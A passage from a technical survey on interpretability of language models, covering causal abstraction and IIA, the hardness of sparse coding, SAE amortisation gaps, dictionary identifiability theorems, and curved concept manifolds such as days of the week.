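On the four inputs, $V$ equals XOR and $W$ equals OR. The sum that determines the output is $A + B + 2C = 4W - 3V$. Even after patching $V$ or $W$ from any input into any other, this sum reaches 2 exactly when $W = 1$ and $V = 0$. The network therefore has an IIA of 1 for the algorithm "OR but not XOR", although none of its neurons computes XOR. A different linear map, which uses the sum $A + B + 2C$ as a coordinate, gives an IIA of 1 for "compute AND, then pass it on".

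Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove much more generally that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, if the map may be non-linear and four further assumptions hold. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can; that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer; that in every layer, some activation vector leads to each output; and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

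The result holds because a sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself, leaving the network only to output the answer. Each input produces a distinct activation vector, so the map can identify the input and write the algorithm's intermediate values into separate coordinates. When someone patches one of these coordinates, the inverse map turns the altered code back into activations. There are always activations that make the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm requires, so the inverse map can choose those.

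Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the same naming task as Chen and colleagues. The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They also achieved high accuracy on the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A perfect IIA with such a map is therefore not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

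Sutter and colleagues discuss generalisation as a possible reply to their theorem, which shows only that a perfect map exists. They compare this to extreme overfitting. A learned map had low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) when they tested it on sentences with names absent from its training data. New names are therefore a useful control, because a map that has found the model's own variable for word order should not depend on which names appear. An ordinary held-out test set is too weak, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, even in random models.

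A second reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the IIA of a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally. The IIA of a linear map sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. A linear map may also miss a variable that the model encodes non-linearly.

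Linear maps can also find false pathways. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. Rotations were too inflexible to recover meaningful representations in some tasks, but a more flexible kind of linear map made false pathways more likely. In one grammatical task, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

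*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each of these variables its own non-overlapping block of the network's variables. This helps if the blocks consist of neurons. But if a researcher can recode the layer first, the blocks consist of whatever coordinates the recoding creates, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies again.

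Philosophers have faced the same difficulty when asking when a physical system implements a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recall that early accounts required only some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Critics responded with "triviality arguments", which convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter. Geiger and colleagues warn that if the limits on the mapping are looser, we may attribute too many representations to a system, and they think the question is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Choosing those limits for a neural network requires an assumption about how it encodes its features, and interchange interventions alone cannot verify that assumption.

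## If the features were known, could the active ones be computed?

The most common assumption about how a network encodes features is that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Even if this is true and the dictionary is known, we still have to work out which directions are active in a given vector, and how strongly. This was easy for the three colours in the first section, but with 16,384 directions, of which 64 are active at once, there are more than $10^{180}$ possible sets of active directions.

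### Finding the fewest directions

Let the columns $w_1, \dots, w_F$ of a matrix $D$ be the directions, and let the code $z$ list the amount of each. Writing $\lVert z \rVert_0$ for the number of nonzero amounts, the problem is

$$\min_z \lVert z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert Dz - h \rVert_2 \le \epsilon.$$

Natarajan (1995) proved this problem NP-hard in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*. Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997) proved a similar result in *Adaptive Greedy Approximations*. Both proofs are reductions from exact cover by three-element sets, the problem of deciding, given $n$ elements and a list of triples, whether some $n/3$ of the triples contain every element exactly once.

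The reduction gives the activation space one coordinate for each element and the dictionary one direction for each triple. A triple's direction has a 1 at each of its three elements and 0 elsewhere. The question is whether $n/3$ directions are enough to rebuild the vector $h$, which has a 1 in every coordinate. Here are two cases with six elements and four triples, where $h = (1,1,1,1,1,1)$ and the limit is two directions.

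| Triples | Exact covers | Sparsest code |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {1,2,4}, {3,5,6} | The first two triples, or the last two | Two directions, each with amount 1 |
| {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {1,5,6}, {2,4,6} | None | Four directions, each with amount ½ |

In the second list, any two triples share an element, so together they cover only five coordinates and the sixth stays at 0. In general, an exact cover gives a code with $n/3$ directions, each with amount 1. Conversely, $n/3$ directions contain only $n$ ones in total, and each of the $n$ coordinates needs at least one, so no two triples can overlap. A fast algorithm for finding the sparsest code would therefore solve exact cover, which is NP-hard.

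The problem stays hard if we allow some error. Each element that the chosen triples miss adds 1 to the squared error, so the proof works for any $\epsilon$ below 1. SAEs usually have larger errors, often several percent of the vector's squared length. To cover them, we can add a coordinate where every direction is zero and set $h$ there so that this coordinate alone accounts for almost all of the permitted error. The other coordinates then have to be nearly exact, as before.

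Choosing the directions is the difficult part, since all the amounts in an exact cover are 1. *An SDP Relaxation for the Sparse Integer Least Squares Problem* (2022) uses the same reduction to prove that the problem is NP-hard even when the amounts must be whole numbers. Statisticians face a similar choice when they look for a few variables that explain a set of measurements. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) also proves that problem hard by reduction from exact cover.

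Finding a code only somewhat longer than the shortest is also hard in the worst case. If the sets may have any size, the same construction applies to covering all elements with as few sets as possible. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a code within a factor of about $\ln F$ of the shortest. However, Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, solved small cases exactly by branch-and-cut, which rules out large groups of candidates without testing each one.

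### When the directions overlap only slightly

The dictionaries in the hardness proof can contain directions that are hard to tell apart, such as {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}. If all directions are scaled to length 1, the dot product of these two is ⅔. The largest such overlap in a dictionary is its mutual coherence:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |w_i \cdot w_j|.$$

When $\mu$ is small enough compared with the number of active directions, the sparsest code is both unique and easy to find.

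Uniqueness depends on the spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active directions, rebuild the same vector, their difference has at most $2k$ active directions and rebuilds zero, which is impossible if the spark exceeds $2k$. In the first list of triples, the first two directions have the same sum as the last two, so these four columns are dependent. No three of them are, so the spark is 4. This equals $2k$ for $k = 2$, and $h$ does have two codes with two active directions each.

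The spark is usually intractable to compute, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, but the coherence gives a lower bound for it. Suppose $m$ columns, with suitable amounts, add up to zero, and let $a$ be the largest amount in absolute value. The other $m - 1$ columns have to cancel that column, but each contributes at most $\mu a$ along its direction. So $(m-1)\mu$ must be at least 1, and the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. Donoho and Elad (2003) used this to prove that a code is the unique sparsest one if the number of active directions satisfies

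$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

*Greed Is Good* (Tropp, 2004) showed that under the same condition a simple method called orthogonal matching pursuit finds this code. The method picks the direction whose dot product with $h$ is largest in absolute value, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After each pick, it uses least squares to recalculate the amounts of all the directions chosen so far.

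To see why the first pick is right, let $a$ again be the largest amount. The corresponding direction has a score of at least $a - (k-1)\mu a$, because each of the other active directions reduces it by at most $\mu a$. An inactive direction has a score of at most $k\mu a$. The first bound is larger than the second exactly when $k$ satisfies the inequality above. The remainder is a sum of the same $k$ directions, so the argument applies to every step, and the method finishes after $k$ steps. Tropp proved the same guarantee for basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute amounts instead of the number of nonzero ones. Basis pursuit is a linear program, so it is solvable in polynomial time.

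When coherence is high, however, the search can be NP-hard. *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (2017) proves this for dictionaries whose coherence is only slightly above ½.

### What the guarantee covers in GPT-2

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions cannot have arbitrarily low coherence. The Welch bound gives the minimum:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}}.$$

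The main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues uses SAEs with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a trained dictionary. By the Welch bound, $\mu$ is at least about 0.035, so $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$ is at most 14.7. The guarantee can therefore cover at most 14 active directions, but these SAEs use 64. Covering 64 would require an activation space with more than 8,000 dimensions. In a real dictionary, $\mu$ may be much larger than the Welch bound. A single pair of directions with a dot product of 0.7 would reduce the guarantee to one active direction.

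The search may still succeed in GPT-2 with more than 14 active directions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the three colour directions have a coherence of ½, so the guarantee covers only one active colour, yet any mixture of two colours has a unique code if the amounts cannot be negative.

The guarantee is cautious because it allows for every active direction interfering as strongly as the worst pair, and always in the harmful direction. With random directions, much of the interference cancels out. The theory of compressed sensing shows that for most random dictionaries, efficient methods can find $k$ active directions among $F$ in roughly $k \ln(F/k)$ dimensions, up to a constant factor. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, recovery improved sharply when that factor was about 2. For the GPT-2 dictionary this gives

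$$2 \times 64 \times \ln(16{,}384/64) \approx 710$$

dimensions, slightly fewer than the 768 available. Learned directions are not random, and real activations may not be exact sums of them, so this is only a rough indication. But it suggests that 64 active directions could be within reach, even though the coherence guarantee stops at 14.

### One matrix product instead of a search

An SAE replaces this search with its encoder's single matrix product and threshold. Suppose the encoder simply takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction in the dictionary. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write the score of direction $i$ as

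$$w_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, z_j.$$

The first term is the amount we want, and the sum is interference from the other active directions.

In the colour example, each pair of directions has a dot product of −½. Full red alone gives scores of 1 for red and −½ for green and blue, so ReLU recovers it perfectly. Full red with one third green gives scores of about 0.83 for red, −0.17 for green and −0.67 for blue, so ReLU removes the green. Matching pursuit restricted to positive amounts would pick red first and subtract its contribution. Green then scores 0.25 on the remainder, so it is picked next, and least squares gives the correct amounts of 1 and ⅓.

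A trained encoder's weights can differ from the dictionary's directions, but they must be the same for every input. Researchers call this amortised inference, because the computation used to train one function is spread over all the inputs on which it replaces a search. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best available ones. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

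O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an ordinary SAE encoder, which applies one matrix product and a simple nonlinearity, cannot recover all the codes that a search could. The theorem applies when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions and a search could recover every code with up to $K$ active features, for some $K$ of at least 2.

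The proof assumes that such an encoder exists and derives a contradiction. Let $m_{ij}$ be the contribution of one unit of feature $j$ to the score of latent $i$.

1. When feature $i$ is active alone with amount 1, latent $i$ must have a score of 1, so $m_{ii} = 1$.
2. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active with amount 1, the score of latent $i$ is $m_{ii} + m_{ij}$. It must still be 1, so $m_{ij} = 0$.
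3. The same holds for every pair, so the contributions form the $F \times F$ identity matrix, which has rank $F$.
4. But this matrix is $W_{\mathrm{enc}} D$, which maps the code into $d$ dimensions and back, so its rank is at most $d$, which is less than $F$.

O'Neill and colleagues state the proof for encoders without biases and say that it extends to encoders with biases. The argument also applies to TopK, which doesn't change the scores it keeps.

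The theorem requires exact amounts for every possible sparse code, which is more than most researchers need. It doesn't establish how large the errors are or how often they occur. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the theorem is compatible with earlier theorems in which a one-step encoder, with weights close enough to the true dictionary, finds the active features of most randomly drawn codes.

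Vafaii and colleagues also prove a limit on determining only whether a feature is active. In their setting, features are either on or off, and the activations contain random noise. They show that if a feature's direction overlaps with another feature's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum of the activations gives, for every input, the exact probability that the feature is on.

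They illustrate this with a wet lawn, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof suggests rain and so makes the sprinkler less likely. If the lawn is dry, the state of the roof barely changes how likely the sprinkler is, but a weighted sum must give the roof the same weight in both cases. This result covers ReLU encoders and several variants, but not TopK, where whether a latent is active depends on the scores of all the others.

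### Measuring the amortisation gap

Measuring the gap directly requires data with a known dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between the true and inferred amounts, where 1 is perfect. With the true dictionary supplied, an MLP encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and optimising the codes separately for each input, starting from the SAE's codes, scored highest. By the rule of thumb above, these data would need about 10 dimensions, so with only 8, some codes may be impossible to recover by any method. They also ran a larger test that should be solvable, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time. In that test they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, and the MLP's advantage was slightly larger.

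Barin-Pacela and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a search can succeed. They used FISTA, an iterative method that adjusts the amount of each feature in an input to minimise the same kind of loss as an SAE's. With the dictionary fixed, this loss is convex, so FISTA avoids the NP-hard search for the smallest number of active directions. Given the true dictionary, FISTA found amounts that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features. The correlation was at least 0.83 for combinations of features withheld from the other methods' training data. The amounts can therefore be recovered accurately on synthetic data of this kind, even though the search is NP-hard in the worst case.

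For language models, nobody knows the true dictionary, so researchers can only compare how well methods reconstruct activations or perform on practical tasks. The most informative comparisons keep the dictionary fixed and change only how the codes are computed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for an unusual dictionary in which each direction has only seven nonzero entries. The trained encoder and a one-step version of orthogonal matching pursuit agreed on about 82% of the active latents. The one-step version reduced the relative error by 0.024, which the paper attributes to better values for the active latents, but it was 2.6 times slower than the encoder. For an ordinary dense dictionary, the step-by-step version was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

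Better codes don't necessarily make the latents more useful. Vafaii and colleagues report that Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) iteratively refined the codes of existing SAEs, which improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well the latents of one type of SAE predicted concepts. But on Pythia-160M, a small language model, iterative inference made latents more selective and generally improved control of the model's output.

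Other comparisons change both the dictionary and the encoder, so they cannot show which change was responsible. O'Neill and colleagues trained three systems on GPT-2 and had another language model explain 500 latents from each, then tested how well the explanations predicted when the latents were active. The median score was 0.83 for an MLP encoder and about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and an iterative method, which they say they had not optimised for this scale. In experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues on Google's Gemma-2-2B, FISTA with its own learned dictionary classified texts with an average accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE. A linear classifier on the raw activations, with no dictionary, achieved 95.6%, only 0.2 percentage points below FISTA.

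Matching pursuit has had mixed results as a replacement for the encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds it into an SAE that selects one latent at a time. Chanin (2025), in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, trained such SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. According to Vafaii and colleagues, they reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but took much longer to train and predicted concepts less well, and Chanin advised against them as a first choice. Matching pursuit is still computationally feasible for large models. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* uses it with a dictionary of sampled activations, which takes about 1% of an SAE's training time, and applies it to Llama-3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters.

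Vafaii and colleagues' own iterative system did better than ordinary SAEs on the same Gemma model. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a represented object without changing the others, compared with 0.748 for the best ordinary SAE trained on the same amount of data. But another iterative method, which learned its dictionary differently, scored only 0.685, so iterative inference alone doesn't explain the improvement.

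To test the dictionary and encoder separately, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionaries that SAEs had learned from their synthetic data and replaced the encoders with FISTA, which had worked well with the true dictionary. Recovery barely improved, even when FISTA started from the SAE's own codes, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

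## When does the data determine the features themselves?

Someone who trains an SAE has only the activations, and must find the directions and the amounts together. A perfect fit does not show that the directions are right. Suppose a model has two features, with directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and we observe four activation vectors: (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3). Now turn both directions by 45°:

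$$w_1' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1), \qquad w_2' = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(-1, 1).$$

The turned directions also rebuild every vector exactly. For example, $(2, 0) = \sqrt2\, w_1' - \sqrt2\, w_2'$. The same works for any rotation $R$, because the amounts can undo whatever the rotation does to the directions:

$$D z = (D R^{\mathsf T})(R z).$$

Sparsity distinguishes the original directions from the turned ones. The original directions need one active feature for each vector, and the turned ones need two. No other pair of lines through the origin passes through all four points, so a limit of one active feature per vector leaves only the original directions.

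However, a sparsity limit helps only if it rules out some alternatives. In the colour example, allowing at most two active colours gave each point a unique code, but only because the directions were known. If they are unknown, any three directions in the plane that surround the origin fit the data equally well. They divide the plane into three wedges, so every point is a nonnegative combination of the two directions bordering its wedge. If only one colour were ever active, the points would lie on three rays, and those rays would give the directions.

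### Unique up to order and scale

Some differences between dictionaries are harmless. One can list the features in another order, or double the length of a direction and halve its amounts. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the features and $\Lambda$ a diagonal matrix that rescales them, then

$$D z = (D \Lambda^{-1} P^{\mathsf T})(P \Lambda z).$$

Holding the directions at length 1 fixes the scale, and forbidding negative amounts fixes the sign. The order remains arbitrary.

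The classical theorems concern $N$ vectors $h_i = D z_i$, built from $F$ directions with at most $k$ active at once. They assume the spark condition from the previous section, that no two different codes with $k$ active features give the same vector. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the Uniqueness of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, proved that $D$ is then unique up to order and scale if the data are varied enough. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, list the further assumptions of that proof:

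- The rival dictionary satisfies the spark condition too.
- Every code, true or rival, has exactly $k$ active features.
- Every possible set of $k$ features is the active set of at least $k + 1$ samples.
- Any $k + 1$ samples with the same active set span $k$ dimensions, and any $k + 1$ with different active sets span $k + 1$.

Hillar and Sommer removed the assumptions about the rival, which may now be any dictionary of $F$ directions that rebuilds the data with at most $k$ active. If someone draws the amounts at random, $k + 1$ samples from each active set are enough with probability one, which makes

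$$N = (k+1)\binom{F}{k}.$$

They also construct one fixed collection of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ codes that works for every dictionary with the spark condition.

The proof is short for $k = 1$. Each sample is a multiple of one true direction and of one rival direction, so these two are parallel. Two true directions can't be parallel to the same rival direction, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. So the rival dictionary is the true dictionary with its directions reordered and rescaled. For $k = 2$, the samples with features 1 and 2 active fill a plane, as do those with features 1 and 3, and the two planes meet in the line of feature 1. A rival dictionary with the same number of directions can reproduce all such planes only if its directions lie on the lines of the true features.

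If two of ten features are active at once, there are 45 possible active sets, so 135 random samples suffice, or 4,050 from the fixed collection. The GPT-2 dictionary from the previous section has more than $10^{180}$ possible active sets, far more than any dataset could cover. Nobody has shown that so many samples are necessary, and the newer theorems below need much less variety. But the proof does require features to appear in different combinations, which more text of the same kind doesn't provide.

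### Unique answers that are hard to find

These theorems say when only one dictionary fits. They give no fast way of finding it. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, studied the problem of rebuilding a data matrix $H$ exactly with as few nonzero amounts as possible:

$$\min_{D,\,Z} \lVert Z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D Z = H.$$

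He proved it NP-hard even when the dictionary has only as many directions as dimensions. The reduction is from the NP-hard problem of finding, for a given matrix $M$, an invertible matrix $B$ such that $BM$ has as few nonzero entries as possible. Setting $H = M$ turns this into dictionary learning, since the best dictionary $D$ gives $B = D^{-1}$ and the codes are $Z = BM$. Under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee codes whose number of nonzero entries is within a factor of $2^{(\log d)^{1-\varepsilon}}$ of the minimum, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. That factor grows faster than any power of $\log d$. The problem becomes trivial if the dictionary may have as many directions as there are samples, because each sample can be its own direction.

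Allowing errors does not make finding the directions easy. *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (2015) proves that minimising the squared error is NP-hard even with two directions and one active per sample. The task is then to choose two lines through the origin that minimise the total squared distance from each point in a high-dimensional space to its nearer line. If every point lay exactly on one of two such lines, any two points in non-parallel directions would determine both, so the hard cases are those where no two lines fit the points exactly.

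Fast algorithms can work when the data really do come from a sparse dictionary. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes when there are no more directions than dimensions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, note that the guarantee assumes random codes, meaning that both the choice of active features and their amounts are random. Dictionary learning with a square dictionary is NP-hard in the worst case but tractable for random sparse codes. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014) extended polynomial-time recovery to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions, provided that the directions overlap little, the active sets are suitably random, and at most roughly $\sqrt d$ features are active at once. SAE training is a different algorithm and needs separate theorems.

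### What the theorems about SAEs assume

The simplest data model has independent features, each absent with probability $S$. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE with no biases, shared encoder and decoder weights, and a loss that measures only reconstruction. They assume that no two true directions have a positive dot product, and prove that the true directions minimise the loss as $S$ approaches 1. This is because almost every nonzero input then contains only one feature, which causes no interference.

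They also state that this minimum is unique when there are as many latents as features. With a ReLU encoder, that claim needs a further condition. For example, four features in a plane can point right, left, up and down, as they did in the small network that Elhage and colleagues trained at 80% sparsity. A latent and its opposite together reconstruct a vector's component along their line, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$. Two such pairs at right angles reconstruct every vector in the plane, whichever way the pairs are rotated. The loss is therefore zero for every rotation, however sparse the features are, as in the example that opened this section. A penalty on the latents' total activation would favor the true dictionary. For a vector of length 1 along a true direction, the activations sum to 1 with the true dictionary and to about 1.41 with one rotated by 45°.

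When several features are active at once, the interference described in the previous section can lead to wrong estimates of how active each one is, even if the feature directions are correct. In one example from Cui and colleagues, two of three active features are missing from the code.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues drop the independence assumption and allow the number of features to be unknown. They require that each input has at most a fixed small number of active features, whose activations are nonnegative and not negligible on average, that the feature directions barely overlap, and that features seldom occur together. Specifically, for every pair of features $i$ and $j$, the share of inputs with $i$ active on which $j$ is also active must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Any other dictionary that fits the data and meets these conditions either approximately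 matches the true one or splits some of its features into pieces.

For 16,384 features, the threshold $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.8%. If 64 of them are active at a time, equally often and independently, each feature is active on 0.4% of the inputs where any other is active. A single feature that is active on more than 0.8% of inputs, independently of the others, breaks the condition, and a feature for French text in a multilingual corpus could easily be that common. The threshold seems to matter in practice. In synthetic tests with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the threshold is about 6%, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it.

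Those tests used a custom training method that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent is active. Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that training with a simplified version of this method finds every feature. The proof assumes random Gaussian directions, a fixed negative bias, a smooth substitute for ReLU, and that only the weights are trained. It doesn't cover the usual ways of training an SAE.

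### A dictionary that is too small

All of the results so far assume room for every feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what a smaller dictionary learns. They suppose that the activations are exact sums of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, with nonnegative amounts, and that for some $\gamma > 0$

$$\lVert D v \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

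for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. This is a stronger form of the spark condition, since it keeps different codes a minimum distance apart.

If every combination of $K$ features occurs in sufficiently varied amounts, no other dictionary of this kind can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. A dictionary of the same size that also uses at most $K$ features on every input is the true dictionary with its features in a different order.

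Their second theorem drops the exact fit. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the features sorted from most to least common. A dictionary of size $m < M$ recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. In words, a feature has to be common compared with all the features that don't fit, taken together. The learned dictionary must have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. Every input must have exactly $K$ active features, the SAE must allow exactly $K$, and no feature may always accompany another.

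The guarantee is numerically weak. If prevalence falls as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of features proportional to $\sqrt m$, and $\sqrt m$ is only 128 for 16,384 latents. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

To see why features must sometimes occur apart, imagine that every tree in the data stands beside a pavement. One direction for "tree beside pavement" then does the work of two, and nothing in the data could separate them. A milder version occurs when a narrow feature implies a broad one, as "dog" implies "animal". If $a_1$ is the direction for "animal" and $a_2$ the one for "dog", then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

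$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\, a_1 + z_2\, (a_2 - \lambda a_1).$$

Both sides have the same number of active features, active on the same inputs, but the direction for "dog" differs. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary still recovers which inputs such features are active on. The data do not determine the narrow feature's direction.

If common features come first, SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text and counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of directions had a match in the other dictionary. For principal components, which depend heavily on the data distribution,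 the match rate was at most 15% and usually near zero. This supports the prediction, but many SAE directions had no match, and a match doesn't prove that the model uses that direction.

### When two runs have to agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define identifiability by agreement between training runs, since there is no true dictionary to compare against. Their definition requires two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data to have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign.

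Even when the dictionary is fixed, the data may not determine which latents activate. For at least one constructed dictionary, two encoders rebuild the data equally well but activate different latents. This can happen when two pairs of directions have the same sum, as in the first list of triples in the previous section.

Their positive theorem has three main requirements:

- Both SAEs have a low reconstruction error on essentially every input.
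- For any two inputs that occur, the directions active on either one are close to perpendicular as a group.
- The active sets are varied enough: two inputs sometimes share exactly one given feature, no two features always occur together, and the amounts vary freely.

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree approximately, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Researchers can estimate the second requirement from samples, unlike the spark, because it concerns only combinations that occur.

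On synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, a modified SAE with a five-step encoder and signed amounts came very close to this ideal. Its error was 0.001, and matched directions from two runs had an average similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.61 for TopK SAEs. The modified SAE had an advantage because the data included negative amounts, which a TopK latent cannot represent. On the small language model Pythia-160M, the modified SAE again had a lower error than TopK (0.148 against 0.166, for vectors of length 1), but its runs agreed slightly less, with a similarity of 0.80 against 0.81. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. The error of 0.148 may also be too far from zero for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, or real activations may not meet its other conditions.

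### Which assumptions do language models break?

Independence is the least plausible of these conditions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests for SAEs, includes correlated and nested features because real features are rarely independent. Nesting, as when a golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal, violates the low co-occurrence condition because the broad feature is present whenever the narrow one is. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that, in any one run, at most 3.6% of nested synthetic features had their own latent with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some of that misalignment may be harmless because, as the dog example shows, a latent can be active on the right inputs and still point in a different direction. Cosine similarity alone can't detect this.

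Features also differ greatly in how often they occur. In the simplest test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with 3,200 known features and the right settings, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The closely related BatchTopK SAEs recovered only three features, although they reconstructed the data well. When the features varied in frequency, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This bias toward common features fits the prediction of Peng and colleagues that they are recovered first, but the BatchTopK result shows that a dictionary can fit the data well and still miss almost all the features.

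Exact sparsity is doubtful too. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem requires every input to involve the same number of features, but a full stop and a word in the middle of a legal argument probably don't. They consider this a limitation, and their simulations suggest that the SAE's setting for this number needn't be exactly right. There is also no sharp boundary between a feature that is barely present and one that is absent. SAEs leave part of each activation vector unexplained, and nobody can tell whether the remainder is noise, rare features or something that isn't a sparse sum.

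A concept may also have more than one direction. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) considers models that process two kinds of input, such as text and images, and represent the same concept differently in each. If the features are very sparse and the SAE has at least twice as many latents as there are concepts, a nearly optimal dictionary contains both sets of directions. Counting latents would then count each concept twice, even though every direction is correct.

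### The days of the week on a circle

Representing some concepts seems to require a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* and found that days of the week formed a cycle and colours lay on a curved surface. They call such shapes manifolds. The shapes also affect what the model does. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

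Suppose that the seven days lie at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with day $t$ at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{7},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{7}\right).$$

At least two quite different dictionaries rebuild all seven points exactly.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per day | Average sum of amounts | Exact after turning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions | 4 | 1 or 2 | About 1.27 | Yes, by any angle |
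| One direction per day | 7 | 1 | 1 | Only with a second latent active |

A TopK SAE that can use two active latents for this concept has zero reconstruction error with either dictionary, or with any rotated version of the first, so its loss is the same for all of them. A penalty on activity favours one latent per day, while a shortage of latents favours the four directions. The training set-up therefore determines which dictionary the SAE learns, even though the model's representation of days is the same in each case.

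For a concept that varies continuously, such as the time of day, many sets of features can fit equally well even under a strict limit of one active latent. For example, seven equally spaced directions give a mean squared error of about 6.5% of the squared length, and rotating all seven together doesn't change the error.

The uniqueness theorems do not apply to the circle because its two axes rarely occur without each other. In the first example of this section, each feature appeared alone, which revealed its line. Here the data determine the circle's plane but not the axes within it.

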